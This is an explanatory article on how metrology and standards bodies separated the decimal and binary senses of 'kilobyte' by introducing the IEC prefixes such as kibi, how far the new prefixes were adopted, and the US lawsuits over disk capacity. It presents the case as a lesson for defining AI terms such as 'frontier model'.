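# Standards bodies and disputed technical terms: the binary prefixes, and shared definitions for AI capability and safety

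## What did "kilobyte" mean, and who decides what a technical term means?

A kilobyte is a quantity of digital data. A byte is a group of eight bits, each a binary digit (0 or 1), and "kilo" is the metric prefix for 1,000, as in the kilogram. In computing, the prefix has had two meanings since about 1960. Some engineers and manufacturers count 1,000 bytes to the kilobyte and others count 1,024, and both groups did the same for the megabyte, gigabyte and terabyte. In the late 1990s, the bodies that look after the metric system and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical and information technology, tried to end the confusion by keeping the old prefixes for powers of ten and backing new ones, such as "kibi", for powers of two.

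Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now use terms that have no single agreed meaning. "Frontier model" (loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) appears in laws, and "capability level" (a step on a developer's scale of dangerous abilities) appears in company safety policies. Whether a standards body could settle such terms depends a good deal on what standards bodies can do in general. The kilobyte is a convenient case to study because the dispute is simply over whether it means 1,000 or 1,024 bytes.

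### Two senses of one prefix

A processor finds a piece of data in main memory by its address, which it sends over a set of wires called address lines. Each line carries a 0 or a 1, so ten lines can express 2^10 = 1,024 addresses and sixteen can express 65,536. A memory of 1,000 cells would still need ten lines, and 24 addresses would go unused. It makes more sense to use every address, which also lets smaller blocks of memory join into a larger one without gaps. By the mid-1960s most computers used binary addressing, and their memories came in sizes such as 4,096, 8,192 or 32,768 words (a word is the group of bits a machine handles at once).

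Powers of two such as 32,768 are awkward to write and say. The manual for the IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, printed them in full. By 1959 "32K" had appeared in print for 32,768, and in 1964 IBM's designers used K for 1,024 in describing the System/360 computers. No prefix for powers of two existed, so people in computing borrowed the metric one. This did little harm at first, because 1,024 is close to 1,000 and hardly anyone outside computing saw the figures. But usage was inconsistent. IBM described the 65,536 words of an enlarged 7090 computer as "65K", meaning roughly 65,000, where the System/360 convention would give 64K. Some writers used a capital K for 1,024 and left the small k to the metric system, but the same distinction doesn't work for mega, because its metric symbol is already a capital M.

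Disk makers had no reason to count in powers of two, because a disk's capacity depends on how many platters, tracks and sectors the mechanical engineers can fit in. IBM's first commercial disk drive, the 350 of 1956, had 50,000 sectors of 100 characters each, or 5 million characters. Seagate's ST-412, a drive found in early IBM personal computers, had 306 tracks on each of four surfaces, with 32 sectors of 256 bytes per track. Its capacity was 10,027,008 bytes, which is about 10 MB in the decimal sense and 9.56 MB in the binary sense. Network engineers also kept to multiples of 1,000, following the custom in electronics of using "kilo" and "mega" for thousands and millions of hertz. A 56k modem transmits 56,000 bits per second, and a 1 Gb/s Ethernet link carries up to 10^9 bits per second.

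Some products mixed the two customs. The "1.44 MB" floppy disk holds 1,440 × 1,024 = 1,474,560 bytes, so its "M" stands for 1,024,000, which is neither the decimal nor the binary value. A "700 MB" compact disc uses the binary sense, while the similar-looking "4.7 GB" DVD uses the decimal one.

The difference between the decimal and binary meanings matters more for larger units. Each step up the scale multiplies the decimal value by 1,000 and the binary value by 1,024, so after n steps the binary value is larger by a factor of 1.024^n.

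| Prefix | Decimal sense | Binary sense | Binary exceeds decimal by |
|---|---|---|---|
| kilo | 10^3 | 2^10 = 1,024 | 2.4% |
| mega | 10^6 | 2^20 = 1,048,576 | 4.9% |
| giga | 10^9 | 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 | 7.4% |
| tera | 10^12 | 2^40 ≈ 1.100 × 10^12 | 10.0% |
| peta | 10^15 | 2^50 ≈ 1.126 × 10^15 | 12.6% |
| exa | 10^18 | 2^60 ≈ 1.153 × 10^18 | 15.3% |
| zetta | 10^21 | 2^70 ≈ 1.181 × 10^21 | 18.1% |
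| yotta | 10^24 | 2^80 ≈ 1.209 × 10^24 | 20.9% |
| ronna | 10^27 | 2^90 ≈ 1.238 × 10^27 | 23.8% |
| quetta | 10^30 | 2^100 ≈ 1.268 × 10^30 | 26.8% |

In 1964, a reader who guessed wrong about whether "kilo" meant 1,000 or 1,024 was off by about 2%. A buyer who expects binary units and gets decimal ones receives 6.9% less for gigabytes and 9.1% less for terabytes. Microsoft Windows uses binary units, so it displays a 300 GB disk as 279.4 GB. Such discrepancies have led to lawsuits.

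### The bodies and their powers

The two parts of the word "kilobyte" fall under different authorities. The bodies that maintain the International System of Units (SI), the modern metric system, can rule on what "kilo" means, because it is one of the SI prefixes, which stand for powers of ten. But Brown (2025), in *Extension to the range of prefixes for binary multiples*, describes both the bit and the byte as non-SI units, and according to BIPM's *Updated SI Brochure clarifies the status of non-SI units* (2026), such units have no special status within the system.

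Those guardians form a hierarchy that goes back to the Metre Convention, a treaty that seventeen states signed in Paris in 1875. BIPM (2018) describes the arrangement. At the top is the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), where each member state has one vote and a resolution ordinarily needs an absolute majority of the voting states represented. The conference must meet at least once every six years and in practice meets about every four. Member states must carry out its binding decisions in good faith. Only the conference can change the SI's list of prefixes. It did so most recently when CGPM (2022) added ronna and quetta, with ronto and quecto for the corresponding tiny quantities, partly because it cited a risk that unofficial names would take hold if it waited.

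Between conferences, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) directs the work. The CIPM has eighteen members, all of different nationalities, whom the conference elects by secret ballot. They do not represent their governments. BIPM's *International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM)* explains that the committee acts directly or, on matters that need the conference's authority, submits draft resolutions to it. The CIPM also makes recommendations, which can be quite weak. In 1996 it declared strong support for the IEC's efforts to find binary prefixes, but this obliged nobody to use them (CIPM, 1996). The Consultative Committee for Units (CCU) advises the CIPM on all matters concerning the SI, according to BIPM's *The Consultative Committee for Units (CCU)* (2022).

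The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), in Sèvres outside Paris, is the permanent staff and laboratory that serves them all. The same name also refers to the whole organisation. The bureau publishes *The International System of Units* (2019), usually known as the SI Brochure, which is the reference text most people mean when they cite the SI. It has reissued the brochure several times since 2019, most recently in June 2026, but only the conference can change the prefixes.

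The IEC, by contrast, has no treaty behind it. Its members are national committees that bring together industry, government and other experts. Its technical committees write standards, often jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), its sister body for other fields. One of these standards, IEC 80000-13, defines the binary prefixes. The second edition (IEC, 2025) also covers the names, symbols and definitions of units in information technology, including the byte, which the SI leaves out.

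ISO states that its standards are voluntary, contain no legal requirements and do not replace national law. However, a government can make compliance compulsory, as Malaysia's electrical regulations do for standards covering 31 categories of household appliance, according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*. A buyer can also make a standard binding on a seller by writing it into their contract.

Four more bodies matter to the kilobyte, and they did not all take the same position at first. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that writes its own voluntary standards, gave Kbyte, Mbyte and Gbyte their binary values in a 1991 standard and listed both the binary and decimal senses in a 1994 standard. JEDEC, the standards body of the memory-chip industry, recorded KB, MB and GB in the binary sense because its members already used them that way. In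 the mid-1990s, an engineer could easily find a published authority for a kilobyte of 1,024 bytes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, takes the SI position. Its *SP 330*, the American edition of the SI's reference text, states that a kilobit represents 1,000 bits and not 1,024. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the international vocabulary of measurement, gives the same guidance under *multiple of a unit*. Both texts use "should not", which is advisory wording. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a memory maker for calling 2^30 bytes a gigabyte.

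The CGPM cannot force companies to use its definitions, because its decisions bind governments and companies are not parties to the Metre Convention. It decides what "giga" means within the SI, but not how a shop assistant, a chip designer or a court will interpret it.

### Three ways a term can go wrong

The kilobyte is a case of competing usage, in which two groups use one word in two senses at the same time. Both senses are exact, and confusion arises only when a reader from one group sees a figure from the other. A standards body can try to fix this by renaming, which leaves the old word to one group and gives the other a new one.

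Meaning drift is a change over time in what people take a word to mean. In 1900, "computer" meant a person who did calculations for a living. The word now means a machine, and no committee decided on the change. A published, dated definition at least lets later readers look up what a word meant when the author used it.

Coverage drift is harder to notice because the wording doesn't change. Suppose a customs rule defines an antique as an object more than 100 years old. Even if everyone agrees on what the rule means, a chair made in 1930 becomes an antique in 2031. If the drafters had wanted to protect the trade in Georgian furniture, the rule would end up covering mass-produced office chairs too. Renaming doesn't help, because the term has only one meaning. The only remedies are to revise the definition periodically or to write it so that its coverage changes with its subject as the drafters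 intended.

The kilobyte never had this last problem, because 1,024 is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 1964. A term such as "frontier model" faces it from the start, because the most capable models of one year are unremarkable a few years later.

### What the AI terms refer to

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust during training by running the program over large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If 10,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 86 yottaFLOP in SI terms. (FLOPS, with an S, usually means operations per second, though usage varies.) Developers can estimate training compute before training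 starts, but they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a set of tasks, such as repairing faulty software or planning a laboratory procedure, and score the results. The scores depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, what tools they provide and how many attempts they allow.

Laws and company policies attach duties to these terms. A legislature may require the developer of a "frontier model" to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents, and a company may promise tighter security once its model reaches a stated capability level. Whoever defines the term therefore also decides who has those duties. The consequences are larger than a disk that looks 7% too small, because a developer whose model falls just outside the definition may have no duties under it.

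## How did the metrology bodies and the IEC separate the two meanings?

In the 1960s, when no legal duties depended on the word "kilobyte", computer scientists made the first attempts to separate its two meanings, in letters to a journal. In March 1968 Donald Morrison proposed in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal of the main American computing society, that the Greek letter kappa (κ) should stand for 1,024, κ² for 1,024², and so on. Wallace Givens answered in June with bK and bK², though he conceded that a lowercase b, like a Greek letter, would be hard to produce on the computer printers of the day. In October Bruce Martin of Brookhaven National Laboratory suggested dropping prefixes and writing 3B20 for 3 × 2^20, as programmers wrote 3E6 for 3 × 10^6. A year later Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, kept "kilobyte" for 1,000 bytes and proposed "large kilobyte",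 abbreviated KKB, for 1,024.

No standards body adopted any of these. Kuhn (1996), in *Standardized units for use in information technology*, observed that kappa and bK had never gained much acceptance and fitted badly with the SI and with ISO 31, then the international standard for quantities and units. Timing probably mattered too, because the ambiguity did so little harm in 1968 that a new notation hardly seemed worth learning.

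Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed adding a part on information technology to ISO 31 in which kilo, mega and giga kept their decimal values. For the binary values, writers would add a subscript 2 to the symbol and "di" to the name, so 1,024 bytes would be a dikilobyte. He chose "di" because it was short, easy to pronounce in many languages and familiar from chemistry, as in carbon dioxide. Many character sets of the 1990s had no subscript 2, so he allowed an ordinary 2 instead. He also let speakers drop the "di" where the context made it clear or irrelevant, which would have kept the old ambiguity in conversation.

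Kuhn's design was similar to the one the IEC adopted. Both kept the existing prefixes for powers of ten and formed new ones from them for powers of two. But Kuhn proposed his alone, on a web page, and the IEC was already circulating a rival proposal when he wrote it. In a July 1999 update, he noted that the IEC had adopted its own version and that he would have preferred his.

### 1995: new words and a refusal

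The official process began in February 1995, when the CCU, which advises the CIPM on units, agreed a recommendation on binary multiples. According to *A further short history of the SI prefixes* (Brown, 2022), the CCU recommended that people in computing should use the SI prefixes only for powers of ten, and that the IEC should propose names and symbols for powers of two.

The new prefixes came from chemists. The committee on nomenclature and symbols of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) met in Guildford, England, in August 1995. According to the IUCr, the crystallographers' international union, the committee's business included a proposal to the CCU to limit "kilobyte" and "megabyte" to 10^3 and 10^6 bytes and introduce kibi, mebi, gibi and tebi for 2^10, 2^20, 2^30 and 2^40. Kibi was short for "kilobinary", mebi for "megabinary", and so on.

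The proposed names were kept, but their original symbols were not. The proposal gave kibi the symbol kb and mebi the symbol Mb, but the same report used kb and Mb as abbreviations for kilobyte and megabyte. Many engineers also wrote Mb for megabit. A kibibyte would have been written as "kbbyte". The CCU had not accepted the proposal by the time of the report, and the union invited its members to suggest less confusing terms.

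The CIPM considered the CCU's recommendation in October 1995 and took no action. Its *Procès-verbaux de la 84e session* (1995) record that Terry Quinn, the director of the BIPM, read the recommendation out and asked for comments, and that the members thought it was "now too late to influence the world of information technology".

The same discussion dealt with the committee's authority over units outside the SI. The CCU had been sorting these units into tables for the next edition of the SI Brochure, and some of its decisions had caused offence. The crystallographers' union, for example, had objected strongly to a plan to discourage the ångström, a unit of 10^-10 metres used for the distances between atoms. The CIPM preferred to move slowly against any non-SI unit that a scientific community still used widely. Its members noted that it had formal authority to make certain decisions about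 the SI, but that its authority over other units was "only a moral one". The byte is a non-SI unit, so the committee could do little more than advise computer makers on what to call a block of 1,024 bytes.

### 1996 to 1999: the CIPM backs the IEC, and the IEC writes the standard

Eleven months later the CIPM changed its mind. In the meantime, in June 1996, a working group of the IEC's technical committee on quantities and units had filed a formal proposal to add kibi, mebi, gibi and tebi to the IEC standard on letter symbols for telecommunications and electronics. The proposal also changed the symbols to Ki, Mi, Gi and Ti, which did not clash with the abbreviations for kilobyte and megabit as the earlier ones had.

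At its meeting of 24 to 26 September 1996, the CIPM adopted Recommendation 2, *Binary multiples of units used in information technology*. The committee observed that information technology increasingly needed to express multiples of the bit and byte, and that using SI prefixes for binary multiples caused confusion. It recalled that the SI prefixes "represent strictly powers of ten", as they had since the CGPM adopted the first of them in 1960, and noted that the IEC and others were already looking for alternatives. In the only operative sentence, the committee strongly supported the IEC's effort to agree on names and symbols for binary multiples. The recommendation proposes no names itself and places no requirements on computer makers.

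The CIPM restated what the SI prefixes had always meant and backed another organisation's project, and the IEC then defined the new prefixes in its own standard. The BIPM, the metrologists' staff and laboratory, did not rule that a kilobyte is 1,000 bytes and that 1,024 bytes are a kibibyte, though popular accounts often say it did. The confusion may come from the BIPM's SI Brochure, the official handbook of the metric system. A margin note in the 2006 edition named the IEC's prefixes and stated that they were not part of the SI, but recommended them for information technology. A reader who saw kibi and gibi there could easily conclude that the metric bodies had invented them.

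Meanwhile the IEEE reversed its position, a harder step than the CIPM's because the IEEE had itself standardised the binary values in 1991. Barrow (1997), in *A Lesson in Megabytes*, told its members that "mega" would now mean 1,000,000 in IEEE standards, though authors could use the binary value for an interim period if they pointed it out each time. An IEEE committee had also begun working with ISO and the IEC on new prefixes, and Barrow listed kibi, mebi, gibi and tebi as the names then circulating internationally.

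Once an IEC technical committee agrees on a draft, it goes to all the member bodies. According to Jensen and Thor, in *Organizations for Standardization of Quantities and Units*, at least 75% of the members that vote must approve it before publication. The binary prefixes passed in 1998. The IEC published them in January 1999 as an amendment to IEC 60027-2, its standard on letter symbols, and added pebi for 2^50 and exbi for 2^60 to the original four. *Prefixes for Binary Multiples*, a notice from the time, explained that the new prefixes were not part of the SI but that the IEC had derived them from it "for ease of understanding and recall".

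The resulting standard was still voluntary. But according to the foreword of the IEC's *Quantities and units* (2025), which now defines the prefixes, the IEC's national committees undertake to carry IEC publications over into their national standards as far as they can and to point out any differences.

### 2002 to 2008: the words move into other standards

The IEEE followed with its own standard, IEEE 1541. The text that went to ballot, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Prefixes for Binary Multiples* (2002), had two goals. Keeping the SI prefixes strictly decimal would help the general public, who know that a kilometre is 1,000 metres and assume that a kilobyte is 1,000 bytes. Supplying binary prefixes would help specialists, who need to state powers of two precisely. Under the draft, writers "shall not" use SI prefixes for powers of two, a firmer rule than the "should not" in the metrologists'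 texts.

As an example of the confusion, the draft described a widely distributed instruction manual from 1999, found by its working group, that tried to explain to customers why their hard drives looked too small. The manual used a gigabyte of 1,000 × 1,048,576 bytes, a third definition that matches neither the decimal nor the binary value.

The IEEE issued standard 1541 for trial use in 2002, which gives engineers time to object before a standard becomes final, and made it a full standard in March 2005. It reaffirmed the standard in 2008 and replaced it in 2021. The current version, IEEE (2021), covers the binary prefixes up to 2^80.

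By 2005 the IEC had added zebi (2^70) and yobi (2^80), so that every SI prefix from kilo to yotta had a binary counterpart. In 2008 it moved the prefixes, with their meanings unchanged, from its standard on letter symbols to a new one, IEC 80000-13, part of a series on quantities and units that it shares with ISO. Engineers could then find the prefixes in the same series where they would look up a joule or a decibel. The new standard also filled a gap that Kuhn had complained about in 1996, when ISO 31 had no part for information.

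### How the renaming worked

The metrology bodies and the IEC kept "kilobyte" for the decimal sense and gave the binary sense a new name. They did not try to persuade everyone to count in thousands, because memory designers would still have needed a short way to say 1,024.

Leaving "kilobyte" to the memory engineers and finding a new word for 1,000 bytes would have been awkward. The same prefix appears in kilometre, kilogram and kilohertz, and a single data sheet can list a processor in gigahertz and its memory in gigabytes. Disk makers and network engineers would have had to give up a usage that agreed with the rest of science. The CGPM, which looks after the prefixes for every field, would have had to accept an exception for one industry.

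The new words borrow from the old ones. Each takes the opening of an SI prefix and adds "bi" for binary, and in English the second syllable sounds like "bee". Someone who has never seen "gibibyte" can guess that it is close to a gigabyte, which nobody could guess from a kappa. The symbols work the same way, with an i after the capital letter. (The K in Ki is a capital although the SI symbol for kilo is a small k, so the binary series begins with the letter that IBM's designers had used for 1,024 in 1964.)

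Each organisation also kept to its own vocabulary. This division of labour was already old in 1995. Jensen and Thor place the standardisation of quantities, meaning the things that units measure, outside the CGPM's scope and within that of ISO and the IEC. The IEC also had long experience with units. Standardising them was the first item on its agenda when it began work in 1906, and in 1938 it adopted the system of metre, kilogram, second and ampere on which the SI was later founded. The CCU includes representatives of standards bodies and scientific unions, so a proposal could pass from the chemists to the metrologists to the electrical engineers without anyone having to claim new powers. By contrast, when the CCU tried to discourage the ångström, a word that belonged to another profession, that profession protested and the CIPM asked the CCU to reconsider.

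The weakness of the arrangement is that it required only one side to change. Disk makers and network engineers could continue as before, now with a standard in their favour. Memory makers and operating system developers had to change their labels, manuals and screens for little gain, because their customers had understood them well enough. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, kept the binary usage, and American buyers later sued over disk sizes.

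### 2022: new prefixes before anyone else could supply them

The metrologists acted about thirty years late on the kilobyte, but they had a chance to act sooner on names for larger quantities. In late 2017 Richard Brown, head of metrology at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, learned from a BBC radio programme about the names of large numbers that people were already coining words for amounts of data beyond the yottabyte (10^24 bytes). These included "brontobyte", from brontosaurus, and "hellabyte", from "hell of a big number". Google's unit converter already listed the hellabyte as 1,000 yottabytes.

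Brown gave the CCU three reasons for extending the SI prefixes. Science was reaching larger and smaller magnitudes, and some fields, such as radio astronomy, used non-SI units partly because the prefixes did not go far enough. The third reason, which was new, was that unofficial names might become standard simply through use. As a rough gauge of this, he counted Google results in a progress report to the CCU, *Extension to the range of SI Prefixes* (Brown, 2021). He found 412,000 for the official yottabyte, compared with 114,000 for brontobyte, 76,000 for hellabyte and 60,000 for geopbyte, all unofficial names. Such counts are crude, since they include pages that mention a word only to make fun of it, but the worry was reasonable given that brontobyte had more than a quarter as many results as yottabyte.

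The conference had extended the prefixes before, and CGPM's *On the extension of the range of SI prefixes* lists the occasions, most recently in 1991. The pressure for that extension came in 1990 from chemists, who could by then detect amounts smaller than the smallest prefix allowed for. The CCU added zetta and yotta at the large end because it seemed foolish to extend only one end of the scale. This was lucky for computing, because the larger prefixes already existed when data storage outgrew the exabyte.

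In 2022, by contrast, the demand was for large prefixes, and the tiny ones were added for balance. The CCU discussed Brown's proposal in 2019 and consulted its members and partner organisations from March to November 2020. Seven bodies replied, all in favour. The draft resolution went to the CCU and the CIPM in the autumn of 2021, and the CGPM voted for it in November 2022, five years after the radio programme.

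Choosing the letters was mostly a process of elimination. A new symbol must not clash with an existing prefix, an SI unit or a common non-SI unit, and it must come from the English alphabet because other characters, such as the Greek µ, often cause trouble for machines. The CCU had worked backwards through the alphabet in 1991, from z to y, so Brown continued from there. In *Extending the available range of SI prefixes*, he rejected x, w, v, u, t and s, and arrived at r and q. The capital R was already the symbol for the röntgen, an old unit of exposure to X-rays, but few people still used it.

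The names had to loosely suggest the power of 1,000 they stood for, end in -a for large multiples or -o for small fractions, and have no unfortunate meanings in other languages. Ronna and ronto (10^27 and 10^-27) echo the Greek and Latin words for nine, "ennea" and "novem". For 10^30, the tenth power of 1,000, Brown first proposed "quecca", from the Latin "decem", but changed it to "quetta" because "quecca" was too close to a Portuguese obscenity. The prefix for 10^-30, quecto, kept the c. Brown thought extending the range mattered much more than the names, which were "not so critical" because people who need a prefix soon get used to it.

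The alphabet is now nearly exhausted. For anything larger, Brown expects the metrologists to bring back double prefixes, such as the kiloquetta for 10^33.

The IEC followed in February 2025, when the second edition of IEC 80000-13 added the binary partners robi (2^90) and quebi (2^100). Brown had predicted these partners in 2022. The foreword lists them as the edition's only significant technical change. Quebi takes three letters from its SI prefix, where the other binary prefixes take two.

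| Prefix | Symbol | Value | Short for | Year of IEC publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kibi | Ki | 2^10 | kilobinary | 1999 |
| mebi | Mi | 2^20 | megabinary | 1999 |
| gibi | Gi | 2^30 | gigabinary | 1999 |
| tebi | Ti | 2^40 | terabinary | 1999 |
| pebi | Pi | 2^50 | petabinary | 1999 |
| exbi | Ei | 2^60 | exabinary | 1999 |
| zebi | Zi | 2^70 | zettabinary | 2005 |
| yobi | Yi | 2^80 | yottabinary | 2005 |
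| robi | Ri | 2^90 | ronnabinary | 2025 |
| quebi | Qi | 2^100 | quettabinary | 2025 |

### Does it matter if few people adopt a new word?

Brown also had to answer the objection that hardly anyone would use the new SI prefixes. His general answer, in *Evolution of the International System of Units* (Brown, 2020), is to classify possible amendments to the SI by whether they add something or change something that already exists, and by whether their use is optional or compulsory. These two distinctions indicate how much confusion will follow if some users ignore an amendment.

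The prefixes ronna and quetta are optional. A physicist who dislikes "ronnagram" can write 10^27 grams and mean the same amount. Brown calls the prefixes a neutral addition to the SI because nothing is lost if nobody adopts them. He sees much more risk in a proposal to make the radian, the unit of angle, an SI base unit. Angle would then have its own dimension, as length and time do. Equations that include this dimension and equations that omit it cannot both be right within one system, so partial adoption would do real damage.

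The new word "kibibyte" is clear however few writers use it, because anyone who sees "KiB" can look it up and find 1,024 bytes. But the IEC and the IEEE also wanted people to stop using the existing word "kilobyte" for 1,024 bytes, and that change does little good until nearly everyone has made it. If half of the writers who mean 1,024 switch to KiB and the other half keep using KB, a reader who sees "KB" still cannot tell which value the writer meant. A reader who knows and trusts the standard may even do worse than before, by taking every KB to be 1,000 bytes and misreading the writers who never switched.

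## Did people adopt the new words?

Some people adopted the new words, mostly specialists with a practical reason to. World Wide Words' *Kibibyte*, a note from the late 1990s on a website about English usage, predicted that a decision on the new prefixes was several years away and general acceptance "probably a great deal further". The IEC published the prefixes sooner than that, in January 1999, but they are still not generally accepted. Early publicity probably didn't help. The note quotes a news digest of March 1999 that introduced the kibibyte as a more accurate name for a kilobyte, because a kilobyte "actually has 1,024" bytes. This taught readers the new word but repeated the meaning of "kilobyte" that the IEC was trying to retire.

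No systematic count of usage has been found, though one would be the best evidence. The available evidence comes from standards, product labels, software, support pages and the impressions of people in the industry. It gives a fairly consistent picture of usage in 2026.

| Where | What "GB" usually means | Use of "GiB" |
|---|---|---|
| Disks, solid-state drives, USB sticks | 10^9 bytes | Rare |
| Network speeds | 10^9 (bits or bytes) | Rare |
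| Memory chips and modules | 2^30 bytes | Rare on labels |
| Windows | 2^30 bytes | None in the file manager |
| macOS since 2009, iOS since version 11 | 10^9 bytes | Rarely needed |
| Linux | Depends on the program | Common |
| Scientific papers | Depends on the author | Common where exact sizes matter |

### Disks, networks and memory

Disk makers had nothing to change, but customers can see a mismatch when they plug in a drive. A drive sold as 1 TB holds 1,000,000,000,000 bytes. Windows divides that number by 2^30, gets 931.3, and displays "931 GB". No bytes are missing. The number is correct in gibibytes, so by the IEC's definition the label should be "GiB". Formatting also takes up some space, but that is a separate and usually smaller effect. The mismatch still occurs, and *Why does the drive show up with a 480GB capacity in macOS*, a support page that the hardware vendor Plugable updated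 in September 2026, explains why one drive appears as 480 GB on a Mac and 447 GB in Windows.

JEDEC recognises the IEC prefixes but still uses mega and giga in the binary sense in its memory product standards. Its 2002 standard on terms and symbols includes the binary values, but it also quotes a statement from another standard that this usage causes confusion and is deprecated, and it refers readers to the IEC prefixes as an alternative. JEDEC's online dictionary lists kibi, mebi, gibi and tebi as well. However, its DDR3 standard covers chips from 512 Mb to 8 Gb, all in the binary sense, and a module label in the current format, which JEDEC last revised in February 2026, reads "32GB".

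JEDEC uses the decimal sense for serial data rates, and memory makers quote transfer speeds the same way, so a single module's specifications can use both senses of a prefix. A PC3200 module runs at 200 million cycles per second and moves 8 bytes twice in each cycle, for a total of 3.2 × 10^9 bytes per second, or 3.2 GB/s. A 1 GB PC3200 module holds 2^30 bytes, so reading all of it at full speed takes 0.336 seconds, not the 0.3125 seconds that dividing 1 by 3.2 would give.

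### Operating systems and manuals

Microsoft never switched Windows Explorer, the program that lists a PC's files, from KB to KiB. Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer, explained in *Why does Explorer use the term KB instead of KiB?* (2009) that "nobody else is on the program either". He said that memory and blank CDs were labeled in megabytes, and that switching to KiB would only confuse users. Chen was giving an impression rather than a count, and he overstated it. By early 2010, programs for KDE, a desktop for Linux, used KiB by default, and the Linux kernel reported a disk's size as "1.50 TB/1.36 TiB".

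Apple, by contrast, changed its units two months after Chen's post. According to iClarified's *Snow Leopard Changes How Hard Drive Capacity is Represented* (2009), the previous version of the Mac's operating system showed a 4 GB drive as 3.7 GB, while Mac OS X 10.6 counted in the same decimal units as the drive makers. iPhones switched later, since Apple lists iOS 10 and earlier among the systems that report storage in binary. Apple made its screens match the IEC standard and its own packaging without customers having to learn the word "gibibyte", so counting uses of "KiB" and "GiB" would miss this change.

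Linux developers tried hardest to use both sets of words as the standards intend and ran into the most argument. The 2010 units policy of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, requires applications to show disk sizes and network speeds in decimal units and memory in binary units, each with the matching prefix. File sizes must appear in decimal units or in both. The policy exempts old command-line tools such as df, du and ls, because changing the numbers they print could break scripts that read them.

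Users objected on the policy's web page. Some wanted to keep the familiar numbers and correct only the labels, so that 1,024 bytes would be shown as 1 KiB. Others had checked that downloads were complete by comparing file sizes with a Windows machine, and could no longer do so at a glance. One pointed out that a disc image that just fits a "700 MB" CD (really 700 MiB) now appeared as about 734 MB and looked too big. The reply was that the old display had caused the reverse problem for years with DVDs, whose "4.7 GB" capacity is decimal.

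In *Units policy*, sundaram called Ubuntu's policy very controversial and asked the developers of Fedora, another version of Linux, for their view on it. Debian, the project Ubuntu builds on, gives simpler guidance. The number and the unit must agree, so a program may show the same file as 7.8 MiB or 8.18 MB.

The IEC's prefixes have had more success in large companies' manuals. IBM and Hewlett-Packard have both adopted or recommended them in their general documentation policies. The IEEE finalized its own standard on binary prefixes in 2005, but in 2008 its publishing arm still did not require the prefixes in its main magazines, *Spectrum* and *Computer*.

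### Papers that must still declare their units

Recent papers still explain their units, suggesting that writers cannot rely on readers to take GB as 10^9 bytes. In *XTS mode revisited*, a paper on disk encryption, Brož and Sedláček (2025) remark that the storage industry "is known to mix" decimal and binary units, and they use the IEC prefixes throughout. Binary units suit their subject because the cipher works on 16-byte blocks, and a proposed change to the encryption standard would limit the data under one key to between 2^36 and 2^44 blocks, which is exactly 1 TiB and 256 TiB. Shavidze (2026), in *panvram*, a paper on storing human genomes in a graphics chip's memory, needs both kinds of unit because the method cuts sequences into blocks of 4,096 bytes (4 KiB) but the totals are in decimal gigabytes. Shavidze therefore states that MB and GB are decimal and that KiB, MiB and GiB are binary.

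Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, has to settle two ambiguities, one in the unit of memory and one in the "k" of "128k" tokens. A language model fills working memory as it reads text, and Singh's example model uses 327,680 bytes per token (a word or a piece of one). Singh specifies that 128k means 128,000 tokens, not 2^17 (131,072), so the total is 41.9 GB, or about 39 GiB. With 2^17 tokens, it would be 42.9 GB, or exactly 40 GiB.

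Singh's declaration doesn't settle which unit other sources use in their figures. Singh treats an AI chip sold with 80 GB of memory as holding 80 × 10^9 bytes, which is room for 244,000 tokens. If the manufacturer counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, as memory makers usually do, the chip holds 85.9 × 10^9 bytes and has room for 262,000 tokens.

Astronomers have gone beyond declarations. *Units in the VO* (Demleitner, Derrière and colleagues, 2014) sets rules for the unit labels that observatories attach to shared data, so that people and programs read each label the same way. It makes the IEC's distinction between decimal and binary prefixes compulsory, whereas none of the three older labelling schemes it compares allows binary prefixes. The labels have to be exact because a program can't use the likely size of a memory chip to work out whether a prefix is meant as decimal or binary.

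### The lawsuits

American buyers of disks and memory cards went to court over the mismatch. In February 2004 Willem Vroegh sued ten flash memory card sellers, including Lexar, Kodak and SanDisk, because a card sold as 256 MB held only 244 MB in the binary sense. The plaintiffs admitted that the IEC and the IEEE defined a megabyte as one million bytes, but argued that the industry had largely ignored the IEC. Under a settlement, the companies could keep using the decimal megabyte if they printed its definition on the packaging, and buyers could claim 10% off a future online purchase.

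Orin Safier sued Western Digital, a disk maker, in July 2005. The company replied that its usage was the correct industry standard and that it could not be expected to "reform the software industry". It settled in March 2006, agreeing to give customers free backup software, put a disclaimer on later packaging and pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $500,000. In a footnote to the settlement, it compared the claim to suing an egg company for selling 12 eggs as a dozen because some bakers count 13. Cho v. Seagate, filed in 2006, covered drives that Seagate had sold between March 2001 and September 2007. Buyers said Seagate had overstated the drives' capacity by 7%. Seagate admitted no wrongdoing but offered them backup software or a 5% refund.

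These settlements left the legal question open, though one early case reached a ruling. In July 2007 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim against Hitachi's disk business under the state's unfair competition law because the legislature had permitted decimal labelling. The same reasoning was used again in Dinan v. SanDisk. John Dinan had bought a 64 GB USB drive expecting 64 × 2^30 bytes, but received 64 × 10^9, which is 59.6 GB in the binary sense. He and two other buyers sued under three California consumer protection laws and for breach of contract.

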